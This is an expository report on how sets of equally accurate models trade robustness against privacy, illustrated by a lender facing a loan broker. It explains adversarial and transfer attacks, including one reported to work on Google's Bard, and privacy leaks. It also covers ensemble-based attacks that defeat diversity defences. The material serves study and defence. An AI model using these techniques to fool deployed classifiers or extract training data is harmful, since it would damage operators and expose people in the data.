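# The Robustness-Privacy Trade-off from Model Diversity in Machine Learning

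## What are model diversity, robustness and privacy?

A lender that fits a model to its past loans to predict which new applicants will default usually ends up with several models that predict about equally well. Suppose it deploys one, and a loan broker finds that closing an unused credit card the week before applying turns many refusals into approvals. The lender can stop this trick without training a new model by switching to another it already has, with the same error rate, that gives little weight to the number of open cards. But the broker has now seen two models built from the same records of past applicants, and may be able to infer more about those people than from the first model alone.

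Model diversity is the extent to which equally good models decide differently. Robustness here means that predictions stay correct when someone manipulates the inputs, and privacy means that the models reveal little about their training data. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute both a gain in robustness and a loss of privacy to model diversity. They also point out that this situation is common, because developers produce many near-equal models before choosing one, and auditors or regulators may ask to see more than the chosen model.

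### The Rashomon set

The idea that a dataset rarely has one best model goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) named it the Rashomon Effect, after the Japanese film in which four people witness the same incident and tell a court very different stories about it. His simplest example was a regression in which the analyst wants to keep five of 30 candidate variables. There are about 140,000 possible five-variable equations, and generally many of them come within 1% of the lowest squared error while using different variables. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

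Breiman worried about interpretation, since each good model gives a different account of which variables matter. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) states the consequence that a modeller cannot determine which of the many good models generated the data. Researchers began discussing attacks and leaks much later, and these topics need a stricter definition of "equally good".

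Take a class of models, for example all decision trees up to a certain depth. Write obj(f) for the objective of model f, meaning its error on the training data plus, usually, a penalty for complexity, and let f\* be the model with the lowest objective. The Rashomon set consists of every model f in the class for which

obj(f) ≤ obj(f\*) + tolerance.

The tolerance is small, and Hsu and colleagues describe a 1–3% loss in accuracy as typical. Papers on the subject usually write it as epsilon, which also denotes an unrelated quantity in differential privacy (defined below).

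Most developers never compute this set, but find some of its members by chance while building models. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers and traces the effect to choices made during development, such as how to clean the data, which features and architecture to use, and how to set the hyperparameters (settings fixed before training). It describes some choices as intentional, some as conventional, meaning made out of habit, and others as arbitrary, such as the random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training. A developer who tries 50 seeds with each of 20 hyperparameter settings trains 1,000 models, many of which may fall within the tolerance. Ganesh and colleagues also count models trained on differently processed data, and let the developer define "equally good" by several criteria at once. The narrower definition above holds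 the data and the model class fixed, which makes it possible to list the whole set for some classes.

Sparse decision trees are the main such class. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about a record and ends in a leaf, which holds the prediction; a sparse tree has few leaves. Even with ten yes-or-no features and at most four levels of questions, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees, too many to check one by one. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presented the first complete enumeration, using an algorithm called TreeFARMS. Its objective is the share of records that a tree misclassifies plus a fixed penalty for each leaf. TreeFARMS first finds the best tree, which sets the threshold for membership. It then builds trees piece by piece. For each unfinished tree, it calculates the lowest objective that any completion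 could reach, assuming the open branches make no avoidable errors. If this value is above the threshold, no completion can belong to the set, and the algorithm discards them all at once. The trees that remain form the complete Rashomon set.

The sets can be very large. Hsu and colleagues ran TreeFARMS on COMPAS, a dataset of about 7,200 people released from custody in the United States, to predict who would be arrested again within two years. At a tolerance of 0.01, they found an average of 846,640 trees over five splits of the data. On a credit-risk dataset from the scoring company FICO, which is closer to the lender's problem, they found 300,473 at the same tolerance. They penalized each leaf by 0.01, so the tolerance allows a tree that is as accurate as the best one but has one more leaf, or a tree of the same size that misclassifies one more person in a hundred.

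These counts depend heavily on the settings. Hsu and colleagues tuned the tolerance on each dataset so that the set would usually contain more than 100,000 trees. Xin and colleagues define the tolerance as a percentage of the best objective rather than an added amount. They report about 10¹² trees on COMPAS within 15% of the optimum, with half the penalty per leaf.

Not every tree in the count is a meaningfully different model. A tree that tests income and then debt can make exactly the same decisions as one that tests them in the reverse order. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) reduced each tree to a minimal logical formula and counted the distinct formulas. A COMPAS set that averaged 12,785 trees contained about 2,135 different decision rules, and a set of 666 trees on a dataset about shopping coupons contained 55. The smaller number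 is what matters to a lender under attack, because two trees with the same decision rule fail on the same inputs.

Computation is becoming less of an obstacle. The algorithm in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) lists the trees from best to worst, up to a hundred times faster than TreeFARMS. The method in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) is approximate, but it handles far larger datasets and still recovers nearly all of the set. TreeFARMS also works only with yes-or-no features, so income, for example, has to be converted to "above 40,000 or not". In *ArborEnum*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) enumerate trees on continuous features directly and find that coarse conversion can miss many trees.

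### Measures of diversity

The size of a set of models does not measure its diversity, because the models in a large set may still be similar. Hsu and colleagues use three measures of diversity, depending on the kind of model.

For trees and other models that output only yes or no, the measure is disagreement (normalised Hamming distance), the share of records on which two models give different answers. If two credit models differ on 40 of 1,000 applicants, their disagreement is 0.04. Equally accurate models can still disagree. Two models that each misjudge 20% of applicants disagree on none of them if they make the same mistakes, and on 40% if they never misjudge the same person. On an easier task, where each misjudges 2%, they can disagree on at most 4%.

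Linear models score an applicant by a weighted sum of the features, and the natural comparison is the angle between the two weight vectors w and v, through its cosine:

cos(w, v) = (w · v) / (‖w‖ ‖v‖).

A cosine of 1 means both models weigh the features in the same proportions, and a cosine of 0 means their weight vectors are at right angles. The cosine does not always reflect how often the models disagree. For example, if two lenders use identical weights but different cut-off scores, their models have a cosine of 1, but they disagree about every applicant who scores between the two cut-offs.

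The third measure applies to ensembles, which are groups of models that make a joint prediction by averaging or voting. Each model gets a 1 for every attacked input that fools it and a 0 for every one that does not, and the measure is the correlation between these scores for each pair of models. A correlation near 1 means that the models mostly fail on the same inputs, so a vote among them adds little. This is the only one of the three measures defined in terms of an attack.

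### Attacks on inputs

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model f misclassifies it. The attacker adds a change δ to a record x with true label y so that f(x + δ) ≠ y, while keeping the size of δ within a limit η. Size can mean the number of features changed, the largest change to any one feature, or the overall distance between the original and changed records. A model's adversarial accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that it still classifies correctly.

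The definition comes mostly from work on images, where the limit keeps the change invisible to the human eye, and it is less suited to lending. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), a study of models for peer-to-peer loans, acknowledges that its attacks are stylised and do not fully account for which changes an applicant could feasibly make or what the lender would verify. Real attackers may also use cruder methods than the mathematics assumes. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes how researchers examined 4,600 pages on which a commercial phishing detector was uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring.

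Attacks of this kind, which NIST calls evasion, happen after training and don't change the model. In poisoning, which happens earlier, the attacker inserts or alters training records, or tampers with the model itself, so that the finished model is faulty. Spammers tried this on Gmail by sending millions of emails meant to mislead the spam filter trained on them. Switching models is a defence against evasion, but it is much less promising against poisoned data because every alternative in the Rashomon set learned from the same corrupted records.

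How an attacker finds a change that works depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker sees the model's internals, which for a sparse tree may fit in a one-page diagram, and can calculate which change would turn a refusal into an approval. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's answers to queries. NIST's definition of white-box access also includes knowledge of the training data, but this report leaves that out because an attacker who already has the data doesn't need to extract it from the model. An exposed model is one that an outsider can inspect or query.

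Black-box attackers, who cannot see the target model's internals, can train a substitute model, use full knowledge of its internals to craft adversarial examples, and then try these on the target. The examples often work. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes this property, called transfer, as the ability of an example designed for one model to deceive another, frequently one with a different architecture. Transfer threatens the lender's plan because switching models achieves nothing if the broker's trick also works on the replacement.

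### What models leak

Outsiders can learn several kinds of information from an exposed model, and each kind can harm different people. Distributional leakage reveals information about the population from which the data was drawn. For example, someone who studies the lender's models may learn how often applicants with two late payments and a short job history default. That rate describes such people in general, including those who never applied. Hsu and colleagues measure this leakage by how close the exposed models' average prediction is to the actual rate for each kind of record. NIST lists a related attack, property inference, in which the attacker estimates what fraction of the training records has some sensitive attribute.

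In a reconstruction attack, the attacker rebuilds rows of the training table, with each applicant's income, debts and repayment history. The reconstruction error is the gap between the true rows and the rebuilt ones, so a lower error means more leakage. Reconstruction is also a risk for published statistics. The US Census Bureau studied reconstruction from its own statistics on a large scale, and the results led it to change how it released the 2020 census.

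In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. Models tend to fit the records they were trained on better than new ones, so one of the simplest methods is to guess "member" whenever the model's error on the record falls below a threshold. Researchers often score such attacks by AUC, which runs from 0.5 for random guessing to 1 for perfect separation of members from non-members. The intrusion may be minor if the attacker learns that someone once applied for a loan, but finding out that someone took part in a study of a rare disease reveals a diagnosis.

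An attacker who can reconstruct the training data exactly can also tell whether any given record was in it. Hsu and colleagues stress that distributional leakage does not imply membership leakage, since a model can reveal a lot about borrowers in general without revealing whether a particular borrower was in the data.

Differential privacy is the standard formal protection for individual records. It is a property of the training procedure M, and so of everything that procedure might output. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set O of possible outputs, it requires

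Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O].

Here epsilon is the privacy budget. At a budget of 0.1, one person's record can raise the probability of any outcome by about 11% at most, so an observer of the output learns very little about whether that person was in the data. The guarantee weakens quickly as the budget grows. The 2020 census release had a budget of 19.61, which allows the probability to rise by a factor of more than 300 million, so NIST recommends that operators test their systems with actual attacks as well as relying on the theory. Budgets also add up. If a lender trains ten models on the same records, each with a budget of 1, the basic guarantee for all ten together has a budget of 10. Differential privacy protects individual records but not facts about the population, and several of the papers that NIST cites tried it against property inference without success.

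### The claim

Hsu and colleagues argue that a single sparse model reveals little about its training data but is easy for an attacker to fool. They argue that a large and diverse Rashomon set offers reactive robustness, which means that after an attack the lender can switch to an equally good model that the attack does not fool. However, each further model that an outsider sees gives away more about the training data, through distributional leakage and reconstruction. They expect the added risk to membership privacy to be limited when the dataset is large. The lender can switch to any model it holds, but only the models it exposes leak information.

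## How do alternative models protect against an attack?

### The weakness of a single model

The lender needs alternatives because an attacker can easily fool a single sparse model. Hsu and colleagues prove this for rule lists, which are one-sided decision trees. A rule list checks conditions in order, and the first one that fits the applicant determines the prediction. For example, a rule list could first predict repayment for applicants with no late payments, then default for remaining applicants whose debts exceed half of their income, and finally repayment for everyone else.

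Their Theorem 4.2 sets a minimum for the damage. It assumes that the first rule predicts repayment and that every rule predicts the majority outcome among the training records it catches. Let n be the number of records and n₊ the number of defaults. Some defaults fall under the rules that come before the first rule predicting default, and n̄₊ is their number. If each rule tests a single yes-or-no feature, an attacker who flips one feature in each record can raise the error rate by at least

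(n₊ − n̄₊) / n.

The appendix proves this version; the main text misprints the numerator as n − n̄₊.

The proof concerns the records that reach the first rule predicting default. If such a record is a true default, the attacker flips the feature in the list's first rule, which then applies to the record and predicts repayment. If it is a good loan, the attacker flips the feature in the first default rule, which then applies to it and predicts default. No earlier rule can apply to the altered loan, because it would need the same condition as the default rule, and the default rule would then never apply to any record. The attacker can therefore make the list wrong about all of these records. Before the attack, each rule was right about the majority of its records, and therefore about at least as many records as it had defaults. The lender loses these correct predictions.

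Suppose 400 of 1,000 past loans ended in default, and 50 of those defaults fall under rules that come before the first rule predicting default. The other 350 defaults determine the minimum loss, so flipping one feature per record lowers accuracy by at least 35 percentage points.

The guarantee weakens when defaults are rare. With 20 defaults in 1,000 loans, it cannot exceed two points. It also weakens when rules combine several conditions. If each rule has up to l conditions and the first default rule is in position I, the attacker may need l + I − 1 flips. In practice the damage can be much greater than the minimum. When Hsu and colleagues attacked sparse trees one at a time on COMPAS, FICO and a third dataset about credit defaults, every tree except one lost at least 60 points from a single flip per record.

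These results describe a worst case, in which the attacker can flip any feature. A changed prediction also counts as an error whenever it differs from the original record's outcome. This is right for an applicant who hides a debt, but one who pays off a debt may have become a better risk, so the new prediction could be correct.

### Switching to a model in reserve

Reactive robustness depends on the lender noticing an attack, perhaps through unusual results, an audit, a deliberate test or a complaint from a loan officer. The lender can then look in its Rashomon set for a model that handles the flagged cases better. It does not have to understand how the attack works, but it may not notice the attack for months, because a bad loan may take that long to show.

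Moving target defences are older than this use of Rashomon sets. Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017), in *MTDeep*, took the idea of continually switching between systems from software security and applied it to image classifiers. They looked for "differential immunity", meaning that each attack should hurt one model and spare the others. Their three networks for reading handwritten digits only partly had this property. An attack on a recurrent network cut its accuracy to 10%, while a convolutional network still classified 75% of the same images correctly. But when they attacked the convolutional network, its accuracy fell to 12%, and the better of the other two reached only 36%. A more recent design, in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025), also renews the whole pool of models periodically, so that an attacker's knowledge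 of it goes out of date.

In *Post-breach Recovery*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022) studied a case very close to the lender's, in which an intruder steals the deployed model and the operator replaces it with another version. They counted how many such breaches a service could survive before attacks built on the stolen versions worked on the next one. Earlier researchers had trained ensembles so that attacks would not transfer between members, but these ensembles scored below one. Shan and colleagues' system, Neo, survived seven to ten breaches. However, it paired each new version with a filter that rejects inputs fitted too closely to a stolen one, so its success is only partly evidence for switching versions.

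The reserve models also have to stay good while they wait. Theorem 5.4 of Hsu and colleagues covers a change in the mix of applicants that leaves the chance of default the same for each kind of applicant. A model that was within half the tolerance of the best model before the change is within the full tolerance afterwards, provided that the change is small enough. They measure the change by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and require it to be at most

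tolerance² / 8.

A change of this size can move any model's error by at most a quarter of the tolerance, so the gap between two models can widen by at most half the tolerance. This condition is strict, since at a tolerance of 0.02 the lender reaches the limit if the share of renters among its applicants rises from 50% to about 50.5%. The theorem guarantees only that the model stays close to the best available one, which may get worse. It does not cover the attack, because manipulated applications change how often people with given features default.

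### Disagreement where the attack falls

An equally accurate replacement may still fail in the same way. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found that retraining with a different random seed made an attack less successful but did not stop it. Hsu and colleagues use the disagreement between the original model and its replacement to derive a simple limit on what the replacement can achieve.

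Let f̂ be the attacked model and f the replacement, and measure everything on the attacked inputs. Whenever f is wrong about an input, either f̂ is wrong about it too or the two models disagree. Therefore

error(f) ≤ error(f̂) + disagreement(f, f̂).

This is a form of the triangle inequality. It also holds with the two models exchanged, and the two versions together give

|error(f) − error(f̂)| ≤ disagreement(f, f̂).

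If the attacked model is wrong on 90% of the attacked inputs and another model disagrees with it on 10% of them, the other model is wrong on at least 80%. A replacement that is wrong on only 20% would have to disagree with the attacked model on at least 70% of these inputs. Two accurate models could never disagree that often about ordinary applicants, but they can on attacked inputs, because membership in the Rashomon set doesn't depend on how a model performs on those.

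Disagreement is necessary for protection, but not sufficient. When there are only two possible answers, a replacement that disagrees with the attacked model on an input is right only if the attacked model was wrong. In the example, the 10% disagreement reduces the error to 80% only if all of it falls on inputs that fooled the attacked model. If it falls instead on the 10% that the attacked model got right, the replacement is wrong on every input.

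Disagreement about ordinary applicants may give no protection against an attack. Suppose two of the lender's trees both use the number of open credit cards and differ only in how they treat people who have just changed jobs. They may disagree about many applicants, but the broker's trick of closing a card works on both. Hsu and colleagues still measure diversity in their experiments by disagreement on ordinary records, because disagreement on attacked inputs varies with the attack.

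Other researchers have measured how much models disagree on ordinary data. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) defines discrepancy as the largest disagreement between a reference model and any other member of the Rashomon set. If the lender computed discrepancy on attacked inputs, with the attacked model as the reference, it would have an upper limit on the accuracy it could regain by switching. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports a related score, ambiguity, which reached about 50% among models of similar accuracy. Most of the disagreement came from the random starting weights. Widening the set to include less accurate models added little disagreement beyond a moderate tolerance, so a lender that lacks a suitable replacement may not find one by accepting lower accuracy.

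### The angle between linear models

For linear models, Hsu and colleagues can calculate exactly how an attack on one model affects another. They label the two outcomes y = +1 and y = −1, and a model with weight vector w predicts the outcome for an input x from the sign of w · x. The margin, y(w · x), is positive when the prediction is correct and negative when it is wrong.

The attacker targets the best model, with weights ŵ, and moves each record a distance η in the direction that reduces its margin fastest:

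δ = −η y ŵ / ‖ŵ‖.

For any other model w, this changes the margin by y(w · δ). Since y² = 1, the new margin is

y(w · x) − η ‖w‖ cos(w, ŵ).

By Theorem 5.1, the loss of w on the attacked data is the average of φ over these reduced margins, where φ is any loss function that decreases as the margin grows. If a model's weight vector has length 1, the attack reduces its margins by the full η when the vector points in the same direction as the attacked model's, and by nothing when the two vectors are at right angles. If the cosine of the angle between them were negative, the attack would increase the model's margins.

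An attack of size η multiplies the exponential loss, e^(−margin), by e^(η cos(w, ŵ)) for every model of unit weight. An attack of size 0.5 therefore multiplies the loss by 1.65 at a cosine of 1, by 1.35 at a cosine of 0.6 and by 1 at a cosine of 0. As a result, a slightly worse model can be the better replacement. If the model at cosine 0.6 starts with a loss 10% higher than the attacked model's, it has the lower loss once the attack is larger than about 0.24. These factors do not directly measure how many decisions change.

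Good models can have weight vectors at wide angles to each other only if the data has some redundancy. If income and rent rise and fall together, a model that uses only income and another that uses only rent may be about equally accurate, even though their weight vectors are at right angles. An applicant who inflates their income gets a wrong decision from the first model but doesn't affect the second.

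Shifting the boundary in parallel gives the lender no model that resists the attack in both directions. Models that differ only in their cut-off scores have a cosine of 1, so the attack reduces every margin by the same amount in all of them. A stricter cut-off makes it harder for the attacker to push bad applicants up to an approval but easier to push good applicants down to a refusal.

The calculation relies on the fact that in a linear model, the most damaging direction is the same for every record. In a neural network, this direction is given by the gradient of the loss and varies from input to input. *TRS* (2021) shows that two networks can have gradients at right angles almost everywhere while their decision boundaries lie arbitrarily close together, so an attack on one can still fool the other. To limit transfer, the networks must also be smooth, meaning that their gradients change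 gradually. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) measures transfer by the loss that the adversarial example causes in the second model. For both linear models and neural networks, this loss is greatest when the two models are identical.

### Switching compared with voting

The lender could also run every application through several models and take the majority answer, which Hsu and colleagues treat as a separate form of robustness. A vote can resist the first attack, before anyone has noticed it, but it fails whenever the attack fools most of the models. A lender that switches models instead needs only one that the attack does not fool.

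The difference can be large, as a test without an attacker illustrates. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 language models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When several models were wrong about a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. No one could have picked the right model for each question in advance, but a lender that has found an attack can try its reserve models on the flagged cases.

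Voting works very well if the models fail independently. Theorem C.6 of Hsu and colleagues considers an odd number k of models and an attack that fools each of them with probability at most p, where p is below one half. The probability that the majority is wrong is then at most

(2√(p(1 − p)))^k,

which shrinks exponentially as the lender adds models. If the attack fools each model 30% of the time, the bound is 0.38 for 11 models and about 0.00015 for 101. The bound is generous, as the exact probability for 11 independent models is about 0.08.

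Theorem C.7 allows the failures of any two models to have a correlation of up to ρ. The bound becomes

p(1 − p)[1 + (k − 1)ρ] / (p(1 − p)[1 + (k − 1)ρ] + k(½ − p)²).

With a correlation of only 0.2, adding models hardly improves it:

| Number of models | Bound if failures are independent | Bound if failure correlation is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| 101 | 0.00015 | 0.52 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.51 |

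The attack fools a single model 30% of the time, so a guarantee that it fools the vote at most 51% of the time is useless. If the models fail independently, their failures are spread evenly across inputs, so an attacked input very rarely fools more than half of a large group. If their failures are correlated, some inputs can fool nearly all the models.

The result was already known for ordinary errors. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) reviews several limits on the error of a vote. One of these, the C-bound, uses how often pairs of models disagree and how often both are wrong. It gives the same floor of 0.51 for these numbers. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) proves the C-bound from Cantelli's inequality, which Hsu and colleagues also use in their proof for attacked inputs.

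Even without the guarantee, the vote can fail less than half the time. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses ensembles of language models in which a hidden common factor makes some questions hard for every model. As more models are added, the vote's error rate levels off above zero. If each model fails 30% of the time and the failures have a correlation of 0.2, the paper's formula puts this floor at about 18%. This is better than a single model, but far from the near-certain protection that independent failures would give.

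Other patterns of failure make voting harmful. Suppose three models each fail on 30% of the attacked inputs, and every failure involves exactly two of them. Each of the three pairs then fails together on 15% of the inputs, so the majority is wrong on 45%. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) states that, in general, a majority vote can be wrong more often than its average member, but never more than twice as often.

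Independence is hard to achieve within a Rashomon set because its models usually learn from the same records. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models with overlapping training data acquire common biases, so they cannot be fully independent. Its experiments still found that the correlation between different kinds of models was low enough for voting to help. It also proves that, even without independence, the vote keeps giving the same answer if a strict majority of the models keep giving that answer under every permitted change to an input. The lender would have to check this condition for each applicant, and fragile sparse trees would often fail it.

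A third option is to draw one model at random for each application. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) analyses an attacker who knows all the models and the probability of drawing each, but not which one will answer. It proves that a randomized ensemble is never more vulnerable than its weakest member. Ensembles that average the models' scores have no such guarantee, even when every member is robust, although this does not make averaging worse in general.

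Switching randomly between models is more secure than using the best one alone only if the models are vulnerable to different changes. Suppose an attacker can fool one model on 60% of inputs and another on 50%. Dbouk and Shanbhag show that switching improves on the second model only if there are enough inputs on which the attacker can fool each model separately but no single change fools both. In this example, these inputs must make up more than 10% of the total, which is the difference between the two rates. If they make up 30%, choosing each model half the time reduces the attacker's success to 40%. Such inputs are hard to produce in large numbers because attacks transfer, meaning that a change that fools one model often fools another. Without them, including the weaker model only makes the system easier to fool. Sengupta and colleagues likewise found that choosing among networks with equal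 probability can be less secure than keeping a single good one.

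## How much protection remains when the attacker expects several models?

### Attacks on the best tree

Switching works best against a broker who has studied one model and ignores the others. Hsu and colleagues tested this case on six datasets: COMPAS, FICO, the credit-default dataset, Adult (incomes), Bank (a bank's marketing campaign) and Diabetes. For each, they listed between about 100,000 and 1.5 million near-optimal trees. They then attacked only the best tree, using full knowledge of it to find damaging changes to the records, and measured the other trees' adversarial accuracy on the same altered records.

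Trees that disagreed more with the best tree on ordinary records were generally more accurate under attack. Hsu and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if ranking the trees by disagreement with the best tree and by accuracy under attack gives the same order, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was positive on all six datasets and above 0.7 on four. It was lower on Adult and Bank, possibly because the trees for those two datasets differ too little from one another.

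A rank correlation shows which trees do better, but not how much accuracy the lender would regain. It also uses disagreement on ordinary records as a proxy for disagreement on attacked ones. On Adult and Bank, some trees resisted the attack well even though they made the same decisions as the best tree on every ordinary record tested. This can happen when two trees test different features that normally occur together. If the applicants who own a home are exactly those who have a savings account, a tree that tests for home ownership and one that tests for a savings account agree on everyone until someone falsely claims to own a home. A lender that chose its replacement by distance alone would overlook such a tree.

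Small neural networks showed a similar pattern on COMPAS and on two small datasets about plants. Hsu and colleagues could not list every good network, so they searched for a sample and attacked the best one with increasingly large changes. As the attack grew stronger, the network that best resisted it agreed less with the attacked network on ordinary records. However, their attack took only one step, and multi-step attacks are generally stronger.

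### Ten image models

The most precise figures come from ten models that identify animals in photographs from the AwA2 dataset. Each model first predicts a list of concepts, such as whether the animal has stripes, then uses them to name the animal. Hsu and colleagues attacked each model in turn, changing each pixel by at most 3% of its range, and tried the altered images on the other nine. The table gives averages over the ten attacks.

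| | Animals identified correctly | Concepts identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| Attacked model | 44.0% | 85.6% |
| Other nine models | 61.7% | 90.5% |

The attack lowered the targeted model's accuracy in naming animals by 53.3 percentage points. Switching to one of the other models recovered 17.7 points, or a third of the loss. The other models' error rate still rose from under 3% to 38%, although Hsu and colleagues write that the altered images "transfer poorly".

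A real operator might do better than this average by choosing whichever of the nine models did best on the flagged images. The ten models are also unusually closely related, because they share one large pre-trained network with fixed weights and differ only in the smaller components added to it. They therefore probably share many weaknesses, and separately trained networks might give more protection.

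The shared network also gives a single target to an attacker who expects all ten models. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked a different defence that classified images by the features a pre-trained network extracted. They altered each image until its features resembled those of an image from another class, and the attack succeeded every time. A similar attack could work on the ten animal models, although their added components might make it less reliable.

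### Attacks on several trees at once

Once the lender has replaced its model a few times, the broker has seen several models and can look for one trick that works on all of them. Hsu and colleagues simulated this with up to ten trees on each of the six datasets, starting with the best tree and repeatedly adding the one that differed most from those already chosen. After each addition, they searched for changes that would fool all the chosen trees at once.

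The joint attack became weaker as the number of trees grew, with accuracy under attack rising on average and for both the most and least resistant trees. Hsu and colleagues conclude that diversity forces the attacker to choose between a strong attack that transfers poorly and a weak one that works evenly on all the trees. But the joint attack still did more damage than an attack on the best tree alone, both on average and to the most resistant tree, which is the one the lender would want to switch to.

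Hsu and colleagues measured the joint attack only on the trees it targeted, so their test does not show whether it would work on a tree that the broker has never seen. A lender under attack would switch to such a tree. The test also required each change to fool every chosen tree. A real broker would accept a change that fools nine trees out of ten, so the weakening they observed may partly result from this strict requirement.

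They used only 100 records from each dataset because the search was exhaustive and the computation it required grew exponentially with the number of trees. They knew of no efficient way to attack several trees at once, and counted this difficulty as further protection. That protection may be weak when the trees are small. Ten trees with six leaves each have about 60 million combinations of leaves, which a computer can check, and it can rule out many of them early because they contain contradictory conditions. The broker may also need to run the search for only one applicant.

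### Attacks that learn from many models

An attacker targeting neural networks can avoid exhaustive search by following the gradient of the average loss over all the models they hold. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) tested this with five image networks, using four at a time to attack the fifth. The altered images almost always fooled the fifth network when the aim was any wrong answer rather than a particular one. A yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan, has only one wrong answer, so the two aims are the same.

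*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains why holding more models helps the attacker. The attacker wants a high expected loss over all the models that the target might be, but can only maximise the average loss over the models they hold, called surrogates. With more surrogates, this average is a better estimate of the expected loss. The paper derives a two-part upper limit on how far the attack falls short of the most transferable one. For a standard type of neural network, the first part shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of surrogates, so quadrupling the number halves it. The second part also shrinks as N grows, and it is smaller when the surrogates are less dependent on one another.

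The main version of this theorem assumes that the surrogates and the target come from the same distribution of models. This is roughly true if the lender picks each replacement at random from its Rashomon set, so that every model the broker has seen helps it predict the next, but not if the lender deliberately chooses an outlier.

Yao and colleagues advise attackers to use diverse surrogates, which seems to contradict the idea that diversity protects the defender. Part of their argument is an identity for the squared loss. If y is the true label, then for any altered input

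average loss = (average prediction − y)² + variance of the predictions.

They call the first term vulnerability and the second diversity. For a given average prediction, more variance raises the average loss, which the attacker wants, but a higher loss does not always mean that the attack fools more models. Suppose the true label is +1, so that any positive prediction is correct. If two models predict −0.2 and −0.8, the attack fools both, and the average loss is 2.25 + 0.09 = 2.34. If they predict +0.5 and −1.5, the average prediction is the same and the average loss rises to 2.25 + 1 = 3.25, but the attack fools only the second model. The lender could switch to the first, so the disagreement that raises the loss here also protects the lender.

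In experiments, the number of surrogates mattered much more than their measured diversity. Yao and colleagues trained 54 small image networks and used up to 18 at once to attack a larger network of another design. Adding surrogates consistently made the attack more successful. Diversity, measured as variance, was about ten times smaller than the loss when they tracked the attacks step by step, and about a hundred times smaller than the vulnerability on one dataset when they added models. However, they added simple networks before convolutional ones, and the target was convolutional, so some of the improvement may have come from surrogates that resembled the target more closely.

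*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) groups models by kind and gradually removes one group's surrogates from the attack. Success against targets in that group fell as more were removed, but removing half of them made no significant difference. An attacker therefore gains more from a few models of each kind than from many of the same kind. For the lender, this suggests keeping at least one reserve model of a kind that no outsider has seen. A Rashomon set in the strict sense contains only one class of model, so the lender might have to look outside it for such a model.

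Attackers can also succeed with fewer exposed models than these experiments suggest. *RaPA* (2025) describes "self-ensemble" attacks, which derive many variants from a single surrogate, for example by slightly disturbing its internals. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) presents an attack that searches for weaknesses shared by several models. It also worked on Google's chatbot Bard, whose internals the attackers could not access. *DASH* (2025) combines existing attacks, and in tests with two hardened networks it improved the average success of transferred examples by 10% and 12% over the best earlier method.

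Even so, transfer attacks are less reliable than direct ones. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues estimated that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time and often need much larger changes than white-box attacks. RaPA also notes that differences in architecture and training still limit transfer to some models. A reserve model that the attacker has never seen therefore offers some protection, but less as the attacker collects models that resemble it.

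### Ensembles trained to fail differently

Models in a Rashomon set differ by chance. Several research groups have instead trained ensembles whose members were meant to fail on different inputs. The first tests of these defences often overstated the protection.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) introduced adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) training. An image network gives each class a probability, and ADP rewards the networks in an ensemble for distributing probability differently among the wrong classes. If one network ranks dog second for a picture of a cat and another ranks truck second, a change to the picture that makes the first network answer "dog" is less likely to make the other do the same. This would not help the lender, because with only two classes there is only one wrong answer.

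ADP's developers reported 48.4% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with each pixel changed by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the original attack had stopped too early, after only ten small steps. When they tripled the step size, accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three attempts per image. They then added an attack that starts from a heavily altered image and works back towards the original, and after a few repetitions accuracy was 0%.

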